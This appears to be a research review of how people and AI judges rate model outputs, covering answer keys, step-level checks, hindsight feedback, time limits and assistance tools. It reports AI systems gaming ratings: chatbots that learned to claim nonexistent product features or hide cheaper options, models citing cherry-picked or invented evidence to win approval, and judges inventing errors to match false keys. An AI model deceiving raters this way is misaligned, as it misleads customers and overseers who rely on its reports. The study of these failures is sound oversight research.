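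### Rewarding the most convincing references

Nakano and colleagues warned that training with their procedure encourages models to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", even when those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

Suppose the model writes one answer from three sources that agree, and another from the same three plus one that contradicts them. The first answer is cleaner, and its sources support every claim. The second has to qualify its conclusion, and a rater may find it less coherent. If raters tend to prefer the first, choosing the best-scoring of 64 answers will favour those that leave out contradictory evidence.

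The team thought it could already see early signs of this, because WebGPT usually answered as if the assumptions built into a question were true. To look further, the researchers wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each of 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions. The affirming questions, such as why the government faked the moon landing, tended to produce inaccurate answers more often. But 60 questions are too few for a firm conclusion, and the models' answers still contradicted the false beliefs more often than they supported them. Nakano and colleagues expected the problem to grow as models became more capable and questions more contentious. Both teams suggested debate as a possible remedy, with a second model looking for evidence against the answer.

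### How well people agree about support

One argument for checking support was that people should agree more easily on whether a source supports a claim than on whether the claim is true. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) provides a useful test. The two Microsoft researchers extracted 560 claims from AI-written answers to 20 questions about the news. Four freelancers and one of the researchers then decided whether news articles supported each claim. The freelancers had passed a 42-claim screening test, received detailed feedback and earned $15–20 an hour. They saw only the nine or ten articles most closely linked to each question.

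The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

| Claims | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| All claims | 0.49 |
| No annotator reported uncertainty (56% of claims) | 0.68 |
| At least one annotator reported uncertainty | 0.38 |

Even trained people working from the same articles agreed only moderately, and much less on claims that any of them found difficult. When Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed the disagreements, they found that some were mistakes and others were reasonable differences in interpreting the claim or the evidence. More careful rating would remove only the mistakes. The uncertainty flag looks like an easy addition to a protocol, and it picks out the claims that most need a second opinion.

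Raters also need the right documents. A rater with only the nine or ten articles could not have settled 13% of the claims. For those, the researcher had to search the full collection of 1,479.

The freelancers were also told not to resolve conflicts between articles by judging which seemed more credible, which is nearly the opposite of WebGPT's third step. Ignoring credibility probably makes it easier for raters to agree, but it treats good and bad sources alike. Because studies differ on this, "supported" doesn't mean quite the same thing from one study to another.

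Much of the disagreement between annotators may be about how much support is enough. In *SimInter* (2026), three annotators rated 105 claims on a four-level scale. On average, 32% of the annotator pairs for each claim split between "supported" and "partially supported". But the annotators were within one level of each other 97–98% of the time, so they seldom disagreed about whether the evidence counted for or against the claim.

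This matters more now than it did in 2022 because many of today's models cite sources that only partly support their claims. Among the Claude Opus 5 claims that Zhang and colleagues tested, 97.7% had at least partial support, but only 37.1% had full support. Without a rule for partial support, each rater would have to decide how to judge most of that model's claims.

More specific categories may help. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) sorts faulty scientific citations into types such as a wrong number, an over-generalisation or a claim opposite to the source. Two annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance, was 0.76 on 15 citations and 0.63 on another 49. Both samples are small, and the annotators had introduced the errors in the larger one themselves, which may have made those errors easier to classify than a model's own.

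### Whether checking changes the verdict

How much source checking lowers the false approval rate is unknown. An experiment could test this directly by giving the same outputs to two groups of raters, requiring only one group to check the sources, and comparing both groups' ratings with gold labels. None of the studies above did this, and no other study that did has turned up, though a targeted search might find one.

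Indirect evidence suggests that people who don't have to check citations will reward them simply for being there. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' preferences between answers from AI systems that search the web, and found that users tended to favour answers with more citations. In a statistical model of their choices, irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as citations that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

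Raters with access to the sources show a different pattern. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons in which 102 researchers judged answers to scientific questions. Each standard deviation increase in the number of citations reduced an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a wider variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points. The same tendencies appeared in a second, much smaller dataset with expert raters.

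Access to the sources may not explain the contrast, because the raters were also experts and the questions were different. The raters may not even have opened the papers. Hou and colleagues counted citations without testing whether they supported the claims, so their result can't show whether these raters would have noticed an irrelevant citation.

OpenAI nearly had the data for a better comparison, because its raters had to complete every step in some cases and could go straight to the final rating in others. But Nakano and colleagues report only one overall agreement rate between raters. Even separate rates wouldn't have shown which condition produced fewer false approvals, because there were no gold labels.

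## What changes when raters are given the correct answer?

A rater who knows the correct answer can reject a wrong one, however well the model argues for it. With an answer key, the raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment would have had little reason to approve wrong answers. Raters still need to check the reasoning, and developers must choose whether to show them the final answer alone, a full reference solution or, when the output is advice, what happened to somebody who followed it. A more detailed reference gives raters more to check against, but it can also make them favour the route it shows.

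### The answer without the worked solution

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had raters judge each step of solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. A model that OpenAI had built from GPT-4 wrote the solutions. Raters marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable and made progress, neutral if it was sound but made no progress, and negative otherwise. The team showed raters the correct final answer because it sometimes helped them notice that they had misunderstood a problem, but withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing them towards one method.

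The team also selected which solutions raters saw. For each problem, the model wrote many solutions and the current version of the reward model scored them. Raters received the highest-scoring of the solutions with a wrong final answer, which Lightman and colleagues call convincing wrong-answer solutions. The reward model had misjudged at least one step in each of these. Raters worked through each solution and stopped at the first negative step. After each of ten rounds, the team retrained the reward model on the new labels and used it to pick the next batch.

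The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To qualify, raters had to match the researchers' gold labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and they received more test questions as they worked.

Only about 14% of the solutions in PRM800K end in the correct answer. For most of the others, a rater who looked at the answer key knew the solution contained a mistake and only had to find it, which is easier than deciding whether there is one. Because so few solutions end in the correct answer, the dataset also contains relatively few examples of the harder case, in which faulty reasoning leads to a correct answer.

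The step-level reward model scores a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 95% each give a score of 60%. If one drops to 10%, the score falls to 6%, so one bad step can give a solution a low score even if the final answer is right.

Lightman and colleagues compared this step-level model with an answer-level reward model, which was trained only on whether each solution's final answer was correct. Each model selected one solution from as many as 1,860 for each of 500 test problems. The step-level model's selection had the right final answer 78.2% of the time, much more often than the answer-level model's, and the gap widened as the number of solutions increased. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-level model scored 72.9% and the answer-level model 63.8%.

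The two models had learned from different solutions, so the team ran a fairer comparison with smaller models, using the large step-level model in place of human raters to label the same solutions in different ways. Training on its step labels worked best at every dataset size. Training on its single verdict for each solution came second, and training on an automatic check of the final answer came last. Lightman and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which the automatic check marks as correct. They also estimated that choosing convincing solutions with wrong answers made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing solutions at random.

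All of these tests counted correct final answers, so they don't show how often the chosen solution was sound. The team also didn't train a model with the rewards.

### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured the soundness of the reasoning directly. Raters at DeepMind saw a reference solution when they checked solutions to primary-school word problems. They marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer.

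| How the team trained the model and chose its output | Wrong final answers | Wrong reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded right final answers; majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated people's worked solutions; majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarded right final answers; answer-level reward model chose | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitated people's solutions; step-level reward model chose | 14.1% | 3.5% |
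| Imitated people's solutions, then trained on an answer-level reward model's scores; the same reward model chose | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The first two models got almost the same share of answers right, so a rater who checked only the answers would have scored them about equally. But the model rewarded only for final answers had nearly twice the rate of bad reasoning.

The last row is surprising because that reward model had learned only from final answers. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions for individual steps agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer-based labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad reasoning is less likely to lead to a wrong answer.

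One of their examples shows the kind of faulty reasoning that an answer check misses. Julia's boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet she rows. She rows twenty feet in sixteen seconds, and the shore is 64 seconds away. How much water has the boat taken on when she gets there? Here is the model's solution, slightly condensed.

| Step | The model's working | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She rows 20/16 = 1.25 feet per second | Correct |
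| 2 | The shore is 64 × 1.25 = 80 feet away | Correct |
| 3 | For every 10 feet, the boat takes in 2/10 = 0.2 litres | Wrong: that is the amount for one foot |
| 4 | It takes in 0.2 litres per second | Wrong: 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25 |
| 5 | Over 80 feet, it takes in 80 × 0.2 = 1.6 litres | Wrong: the product is 16 |
| 6 | Final answer: 16 | Correct, but it contradicts step 5 |

A program that compares final answers would give this solution full reward. Because the rater marked step 3, the training labels would be "correct" for the first two steps and "incorrect" for everything from step 3 on, including the 16.

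Even with a full reference solution in front of them, raters often disagreed about whether the reasoning behind a right answer was good enough. Two raters judged each solution, and the 19.8% in the table is an average. If a solution counts as flawed only when both raters found a mistake, the figure is 7.9%, and if one rater is enough, it is 31.7%. Overall, raters agreed on 87% of the right-answer solutions, but they considered most of them sound, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.34. On the training data, which included many wrong answers, agreement on the first incorrect step was 0.915, though this figure is somewhat inflated because the team had used the same data to remove inconsistent raters. Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer usually has a clear-cut mistake behind it, while a mistake behind a right answer can be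 subtle.

### When the key excuses the reasoning

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges are less critical of a solution when its final answer matches the correct one. Of the 237 solutions they used, covering 79 hard physics questions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong final answer, and 24 had the right answer but at least one false step. Eight AI judges looked for errors both with and without being shown the correct answer.

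When the final answer was wrong, giving the judges the answer key raised the share of solutions they flagged by 30 percentage points on average, and every judge then caught at least 85% of these wrong solutions. On the 24 solutions with right answers but false steps, the share flagged fell by 8 points, even though the instructions warned that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. With so few cases, the fall could be due to chance, but there was no sign of an improvement.

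Average scores can hide a judge's failure to catch errors in solutions that reach the correct answer. Balanced accuracy averages the share of flawed solutions that a judge flags and the share of sound solutions that it passes, so guessing scores 50%. Giving judges the correct answer raised their mean from 64% to 80%. But a program that only compared final answers would score 89% on this set while missing all 24 of the hidden errors.

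It is less clear how much those errors matter. In eight of the 24 solutions, the error was in an exploratory passage or the model repaired it later. In another 14, it concerned a side claim or a calculation that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two solutions reached the right answer without a valid argument for it. Rewarding the other 22 would reinforce some false statements, but it wouldn't reward the model for getting lucky.

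Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the judges false keys. First, they took solutions with wrong answers and gave each solution's own answer as the key. The share of these solutions that the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key and 39 points lower than with no key. In 177 cases, a judge working without a key had correctly identified the first wrong step. The judges passed 98 of these solutions when given the false key, compared with two when given the true one. Even Fable 5, the best judge without a key, went from flagging 83% of the wrong-answer solutions to flagging 19%.

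The reverse also happened when the researchers gave judges a sound solution and a wrong key. Flagging rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the new cases the judge blamed a step in the middle of the working. Judges mostly made up an error in the reasoning to explain the mismatch, rather than reporting that the answer didn't match the key.

Human raters may not rely on an answer key this heavily, and none of these teams compared human raters with and without one. One possible safeguard is to ask raters specifically to look for a hidden flaw. To find bad derivations behind right answers, Mang and colleagues gave an AI reviewer the reference solution and told it to report any reasoning errors and how the answer could have come out right anyway. They didn't measure whether this wording caught more errors than a neutral request.

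### Wrong keys and valid alternatives

False keys also occur outside experiments, in published test sets. While preparing their questions, Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 physics items from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions, and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically unsound. The main audit for *Physics* (2025), a set of university-level problems, corrected a reference answer in 245 problems, and a final review removed 75 more with confirmed defects. A rater who trusts a false key will reward a model that has learned the same mistake.

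The reference answer can also be just one of several defensible answers. One physics question, about metal fatigue, required assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer used ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that used one million would lose the reward despite good reasoning.

Giving raters full solutions adds another risk, because they may treat any other method as a mistake. Uesato and colleagues saw something similar when they asked raters to correct faulty steps as well as mark them. Some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution even where the model had been following a different, valid approach, and the team dropped the task. This partly supports Lightman and colleagues' decision to withhold the reference, but it concerns how raters rewrote steps, not which ones they rejected. No study here counted how many valid alternatives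 raters reject because of a reference solution.

The evidence on AI graders is about false reference solutions. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), graders that received a deliberately false solution gave some correct student answers almost no marks because those answers differed from it. The graders could still rank answers fairly well, though Gemini 3 Pro's correlation with human rankings fell from 0.845 without a reference to 0.744 with the false one.

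### Expert raters with official solutions

A proof may have no final answer to compare, so the only possible key is a reference solution. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) used official solutions to grade 200 AI-written answers to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of them open-ended. To address the risk of bias, they told raters that the reference showed one valid approach and might not be the only one. Raters had to check that each step followed from earlier ones and that any theorem used actually applied. A step that depended on an earlier mistake counted as wrong even if its own logic was sound.

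The 52 raters, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, could also use the internet, mathematical software and AI models. Each solution went through an initial grading and three rounds of review. Even with a full reference, the hard proofs were slow to check. Grading took 90 minutes on average and reviewing 63, or about 510 hours for the 200 solutions.

Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 AI verifiers, which didn't see the official solutions, against the experts' labels. The table shows four of these verifiers. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the verifier had to name the first incorrect step.

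| AI verifier | Wrong solutions approved | Right solutions rejected | Wrong solutions where it named the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.3% | 14.3% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5% | 19.0% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.1% | 2.4% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.7% | 2.4% | 12.0% |

The weaker verifiers failed by approving nearly everything. One open model accepted a proof that established an equality at a single point and then treated it as true in general, an error the experts had caught. GPT-5 approved few wrong solutions, but it often failed to locate the error. A reward based on its overall verdict would therefore be more reliable than one based on the step it marked as wrong.

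The task doesn't seem easy even for newer models. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports balanced accuracies of 86.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 85.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in judging whole solutions. GPT-5 scored 89.7% in the original tests, but with different instructions, so the figures can't show whether verifiers have improved. *LeanPRM* also reports that a small verifier scored 63.1% when trained on PRM800K and 72.8% when trained on labels from machine-checked proofs.

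### Rating advice after the outcome

Some outputs have no correct answer to check against until someone acts on them. A shopper who asks a chatbot which television to buy may be delighted with the reply, then find out a week later that the television lacks the one feature they needed. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which raters see a simulated outcome before they rate the conversation.

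The researchers built an artificial shop in which the chatbot knows the features of three products and the customer doesn't. The customer needs a particular feature, questions the chatbot, and then buys something or leaves. With ordinary feedback, the rater compares two conversations straight away, while with hindsight feedback the rater first learns whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave the ratings, producing 10,000 comparisons for training.

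The researchers scored each result by its actual value to the customer. Leaving without a purchase scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, a customer who buys the more expensive one scores 0.77.

Training on immediate ratings pushed one chatbot's average satisfaction rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the value to customers fell to −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim features that products didn't have. Training on ratings made with hindsight led to lower satisfaction, at 0.41, but higher value, at 0.18.

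Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained in these two ways. Participants rated the service once before and once after learning the outcome.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome (1–5) | Rating after outcome (1–5) | Value to customer | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings given after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

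People rated the two chatbots almost the same before they knew the outcome, so a developer couldn't have used those ratings to tell which one was misleading its customers.

The simulated outcome doesn't have to be perfect. It depends on what the customer bought, not on what the chatbot claimed about it, so the chatbot can't earn a better outcome by exaggerating. When the researchers replaced the large simulator with the much smaller model they were training, the value to customers was still positive, at 0.12.

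The human study tested the finished chatbots, but people didn't supply the ratings that trained them. In a separate check, the AI rater's preference matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, which is encouraging, but the sample was small. The shop is also an unusually easy setting, because after the conversation the rater gets a list of features that settles whether the purchase was suitable. For advice about a career or a lawsuit, a simulator would have to predict the outcome, and a real outcome would depend partly on luck.

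Even in the shop, raters could see only part of the outcome. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one and called it the only option that met the requirement. The customer bought it and got adjustable racks, so the outcome looked fine. The rater would have needed to know about the $770 one to notice the $180 overpayment.

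### Questions without a key

Most open questions have neither an agreed answer nor an outcome that anyone can look up in time. Writing a reference answer for each would require someone who knows the subject, and the answer might still contain errors. It is cheaper to use known answers to test the raters. Uesato and colleagues asked candidates to find the first major mistake in solutions where three researchers already agreed on it, and only 21 of 91 passed. A developer could similarly screen raters on a few questions with known answers, then assign those who pass to questions without them. This assumes that people who catch errors in the first kind of question also catch them in the second, where there may be no clear-cut mistake to find.

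## Do more time and better tools make raters more accurate?

Without an answer key or a known outcome, a rater has to look things up, which takes time and access to sources. Extra time has helped a great deal when it let people read a source they could otherwise only skim. Tools have had more mixed results. Search results and quotations have helped inexperienced raters, but showing people an AI assistant's verdict and reasons tends to make them more accurate when the assistant is right and less accurate when it is wrong.

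### Skimming a passage and reading it

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built *QuALITY*, the collection of questions about long passages that Wen and colleagues later used for their reading task. Hired writers read each passage and wrote four-option multiple-choice questions. The researchers then collected two sets of answers from the same pool of 45 crowdworkers. In the timed version, a worker read the question and options at leisure, then opened the passage for 40 seconds to skim it or search for keywords. The passage then disappeared, and the worker had five more seconds to choose an answer. In the untimed version, workers read the whole passage and then answered all 20 questions about it.

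| Reading condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| 45 seconds, individual readers | 48.2% |
| No time limit, individual readers | 91.2% |
| No time limit, majority vote of three new readers | 93.5% |

The 91.2% is slightly inflated because those readers' own votes helped decide which answer counted as correct. The three new readers in the last row had no such influence.

A gap of more than 40 points probably overstates how much extra time helps on ordinary questions. Writers earned a bonus for each clear question that most timed readers got wrong, which encouraged them to write questions that couldn't be answered by skimming. Pang and colleagues also labelled a question "hard" if most timed readers had missed it, so timed readers did poorly on that half of the collection by definition. The definition doesn't guarantee that new readers with enough time would do well, but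 their majority vote was right on 89.1% of the hard questions.

Practice also improved scores. With the same 45 seconds, timed readers scored 39.5% in the first round and 58.4% in the last, probably because they had found better ways to search.

Careful reading also took only about three minutes a question, because workers answered 20 questions on each passage. They estimated that they spent 50 to 60 minutes per passage. Ten timed questions, each on a different passage, took 11 to 12 minutes. A developer could save time in a similar way by giving one rater all the outputs that depend on the same document.

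Unlike Wen and colleagues' raters, none of these readers saw an AI's argument. Someone who has read the whole passage should be harder to fool with an invented quotation, but this comparison can't show how much harder, or whether raters given a persuasive argument would use the extra time to read the rest of the passage.

### More time when an AI has already answered

An experiment in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) comes closer to the rater's situation. In it, 47 crowdworkers predicted whether students would pass a class, with an AI's prediction on the screen. They had practised on 15 students and had been told that the AI was 85% accurate. The researchers reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions among the 36 test cases. Workers disagreed with these planted errors 48% of the time when they had ten seconds per case, and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds.

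On the other 28 cases, workers disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had. Judging from its overall accuracy in the test, the AI was wrong on seven of those cases, so extra time seems to have done little to help workers catch its natural errors. The researchers had planted errors where they expected the workers' training to be enough to catch them. They suspect that the workers knew no more than the AI about the other 28 cases, which would explain why having more time to apply their knowledge helped so little.

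Time pressure can make people more likely to accept an AI's bad recommendations. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave 316 people logic puzzles about which medicine to prescribe to an alien. When the AI's recommendation appeared together with the puzzle, people working against a countdown accepted wrong or second-best recommendations significantly more often than people with no countdown. People under time pressure accepted fewer of these recommendations if they had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's.

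In an earlier experiment by the same team, each person alternated between blocks with and without a countdown, and time pressure made no significant difference. People who had worked against the countdown kept working at the same pace after it was removed. If rating works the same way, raters used to being paid by the item may not slow down when a developer lifts the time limit.

Raters make some judgements better under a short time limit. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, had crowdworkers judge whether documents were relevant to a search query. Agreement with professional judgements was highest when workers had 25 to 30 seconds per document, and lower with no limit. But readers can often tell what a document is about from a skim, which is rarely enough to find a subtle flaw in an argument.

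### Reading the evidence or reading an explanation

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared two ways a rater might spend the time. Eighty crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims with no time limit. Half the claims were false, and all came from a collection of claims that people had written about Wikipedia articles to try to fool others.

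One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten paragraphs that a search program had retrieved from Wikipedia, and a third saw a short explanation by ChatGPT of why the claim was true or false, based on the same paragraphs. A fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation, and the last saw arguments for each side.

On average, people were about as accurate with ChatGPT's explanation as with the paragraphs, and took less than half the time. They were right 59% of the time with no help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. They spent 2.53 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and 1.01 minutes with the explanation. But these averages include the 22% of claims for which ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, and the results look very different when those claims are analyzed separately.

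| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Claim and Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Claim and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Claim, paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than with no help. This is over-reliance, which means accepting an assistant's advice when it is wrong. People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed a difference. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, even when the quotation or the reasoning was faulty.

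Showing people the paragraphs along with the explanation didn't reliably solve the problem. People who saw both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read the paragraphs, and most said they had based their verdicts on the paragraphs. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw the paragraphs alone. The groups were small, and Si and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding the paragraphs to the explanation.

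A rater scoring a justification is at best in the situation shown in the last row, because the explanation is part of what they are rating. Hiding the justification until the rater has looked at the evidence and given a provisional answer could bring them closer to the second row, much as Swaroop and colleagues' participants did in the version that reduced compliance. Si and colleagues didn't test that order.

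Using the time saved to collect more ratings would make the problem worse. In the time one person takes to read the paragraphs, two or three people could read the explanation and vote. If three people judged independently with the accuracy in the table, their majority would be right about 95% of the time when the explanation was right, but only 28% of the time when it was wrong. Overall accuracy would rise to about 81%, but the majority would approve misleading explanations more often than a single rater would.

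### Putting the evidence within reach

People often ignore evidence that is a click away on another site. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 10–28% of people followed such links in earlier studies. In the paper's own experiment, 208 people had up to five minutes to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or call for more research. They could open two evidence documents in the same window, and 64% opened both for every claim.

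In one experiment, people who could open all the evidence documents still accepted the AI's wrong verdicts 35.7% of the time and its right ones 73.4% of the time. Neither of two kinds of written explanation changed these rates significantly. But only 55–57% of the people who got an explanation opened every document, compared with 83% of those who got just a verdict and a confidence score. Since everyone could open the documents, the experiment can't show how many wrong verdicts people would have accepted without them.

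The documents didn't name their sources, so some participants judged credibility by whether a document contained statistics. Wen and colleagues' trained model won approval with invented statistics, so a tool that shows evidence without its source may leave raters open to the same deception.

Tools that help a rater read the model's own text faster carry a clearer risk. *HoT* (2025) reports a test of highlighting the facts from the question that an answer relies on. People took about 47 seconds to judge a highlighted answer, 15 seconds less than without highlighting. Their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 84.5% on right answers but fell to 54.8% on wrong ones, a false approval rate of about 45%, because highlighting made them more inclined to believe any answer.

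### Google DeepMind's test on real answers

The largest of these studies, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the gold label. The researchers then recruited ordinary raters through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. They could search the web, but the researchers hadn't selected them for skill in fact-checking.

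The team also trained an AI checker, which worked through each sentence in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. Select word-for-word quotations from the results.
4. Explain what the quotations show about each claim.
5. Give a verdict on each claim and on the sentence as a whole.

The checker repeated this 50 times per sentence. A program discarded badly formatted attempts, and the most common verdict among the rest became the checker's rating. Its confidence was the share of those remaining attempts that gave that verdict. For example, if 24 of 40 usable attempts ended in "accurate", the rating was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.60.

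Individual raters working without the checker matched the gold label 75.1% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several raters and 87.7% for the checker. But the checker's accuracy fell steeply as its confidence fell, while the raters' accuracy fell much less, and people did better on the sentences the checker was least sure about.

### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

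Jain and colleagues used this difference to decide who should rate what. Routing by AI confidence works as follows:

1. The AI checker rates every sentence and records its confidence.
2. The developer sets a threshold, in this case 0.62.
3. If the confidence is above the threshold, the checker's rating stands.
4. Otherwise, several people rate the sentence, and their majority vote replaces the checker's rating.

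At this threshold, 280 sentences went to people. The checker judged 60.5% of them correctly, and the majority vote of unassisted raters was correct on 71.3%. In a later round, raters could see the checker's search results and quotations, and their majority vote was correct 84.5% of the time. The error counts below are approximations calculated from the reported percentages.

| Who rated the 280 doubtful sentences | Errors among the 280 | Errors among the other 1,638 | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
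|---|---|---|---|
| The AI checker | 111 | 125 | 87.7% |
| Unassisted raters | 80 | 125 | 89.3% |
| Raters with search results and quotations | 43 | 125 | 91.3% |

People had to rate only about one sentence in seven, and the combined result was better than people or the checker achieved alone. *Deciding Fast and Slow* had proposed a related approach, in which people see every case but get more time on those where the AI is unsure.

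The method's weakness, shown in the middle column, is that about three-quarters of the remaining errors in the best version are in sentences that no person sees. The checker's confidence measures how consistently it reaches the same verdict, so its confidence is high even when it makes the same mistake every time. If these ratings were used as rewards, a model could learn to produce more of the sentences that the checker confidently gets wrong. Having people rate a random sample of the confident verdicts would at least show whether that was happening.

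Jain and colleagues also picked the threshold using the same sentences they report results on, so the gain might be somewhat smaller on new sentences. The method depends on confidence scores that track accuracy, which many AI systems may not have.

### What to show the people who rate them

The researchers tested how best to help raters with the doubtful sentences by running ten versions of the task at the same time, each with a separate group of about 72 people. One group worked unassisted. Eight groups saw different parts of the checker's output, from search results alone to the complete record with its reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The tenth group saw two records with arguments for opposite verdicts.

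Only one version improved accuracy significantly. It showed raters the search results and the selected quotations, but none of the checker's conclusions, and they judged 73.3% of the 280 doubtful sentences correctly. Jain and colleagues' chart gives 69.3% for the unassisted group, but their text gives 67.3%. The lower figure fits the breakdown below, so the gain may be six percentage points instead of four.

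| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Checker's verdict was right | Checker's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the checker | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and isn't reported in the paper. Adding the reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy the most when the checker was right and lowered it the most when the checker was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy was not significantly better than when raters worked unassisted.

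The result matches Si and colleagues' experiment, except that here the quotations did not make raters less accurate when the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the checker may often have found good evidence and then drawn the wrong conclusion from it. A rater who sees only the evidence can draw a better one. Selecting quotations also seems to have helped, because raters who saw the search results without the selected quotations scored 68.7%, about the same as the unassisted group.

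Several safeguards didn't prevent over-reliance. Raters saw an on-screen warning that the assistant's output could be misleading, and they were told to be critical of it. Some versions also displayed the checker's confidence, which was low for all 280 of these sentences. Raters who saw a verdict with a confidence score still did significantly worse than unassisted raters when the verdict was wrong. Those who saw only a verdict, without reasons or a score, did not do significantly worse, perhaps because people find a conclusion easier to question when nothing accompanies it.

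Paying for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. The researchers repeated three of the versions with a bonus equal to an hour's pay for raters who got at least 80% of their ratings right. Overall accuracy did not rise significantly in any version. Unassisted raters did improve on the sentences that the checker had got wrong, from 61.4% to 67.1%, so they could do somewhat better by trying harder. But raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much.

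All of these figures combine true and false sentences, so they can't show how far the quotations reduced the false approval rate.

### What happened when raters got better

The researchers later ran another wave with the same pool of people, who by then had practised this task and, in some cases, similar ones for other teams. Individual raters working unassisted now scored 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1%. On the doubtful sentences, they scored 74.1%, slightly better than the less practised raters had scored with quotations.

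The quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing the complete record, with verdicts and confidence scores, reduced accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practised raters were more accurate on their own, so deferring to a checker that was right only 60.5% of the time could lower their accuracy more.

Routing still helped. Combining the checker with the majority vote of practised, unassisted raters gave 90.3% accuracy on the full set. Accuracy was 90.5% when raters had search results and quotations, and 88.9% when they had the complete record.

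These later results suggest that the quotations contributed less to the earlier 91.3% than it first appeared. The 89.3% came from the first round of raters, while the round that produced the 91.3% was open to everyone who had taken part before. The two-point gain therefore combines the effects of quotations and experience, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed. When practised raters worked with and without quotations in the same wave, the difference was only 0.2 points.

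The quotations helped in the ten-group comparison, where all the groups worked over the same period, so they are probably useful for newcomers. For a developer who keeps the same raters for months, training them may be more useful than building them an assistant. But the study wasn't designed to measure the effect of practice, and some of the improvement could have come from weaker raters dropping out.

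### How fast the raters worked

Throughput fell from about 25 ratings an hour in the first round to between 13 and 15 in the later ones.

| Round | Sentences | Help from the checker | Ratings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
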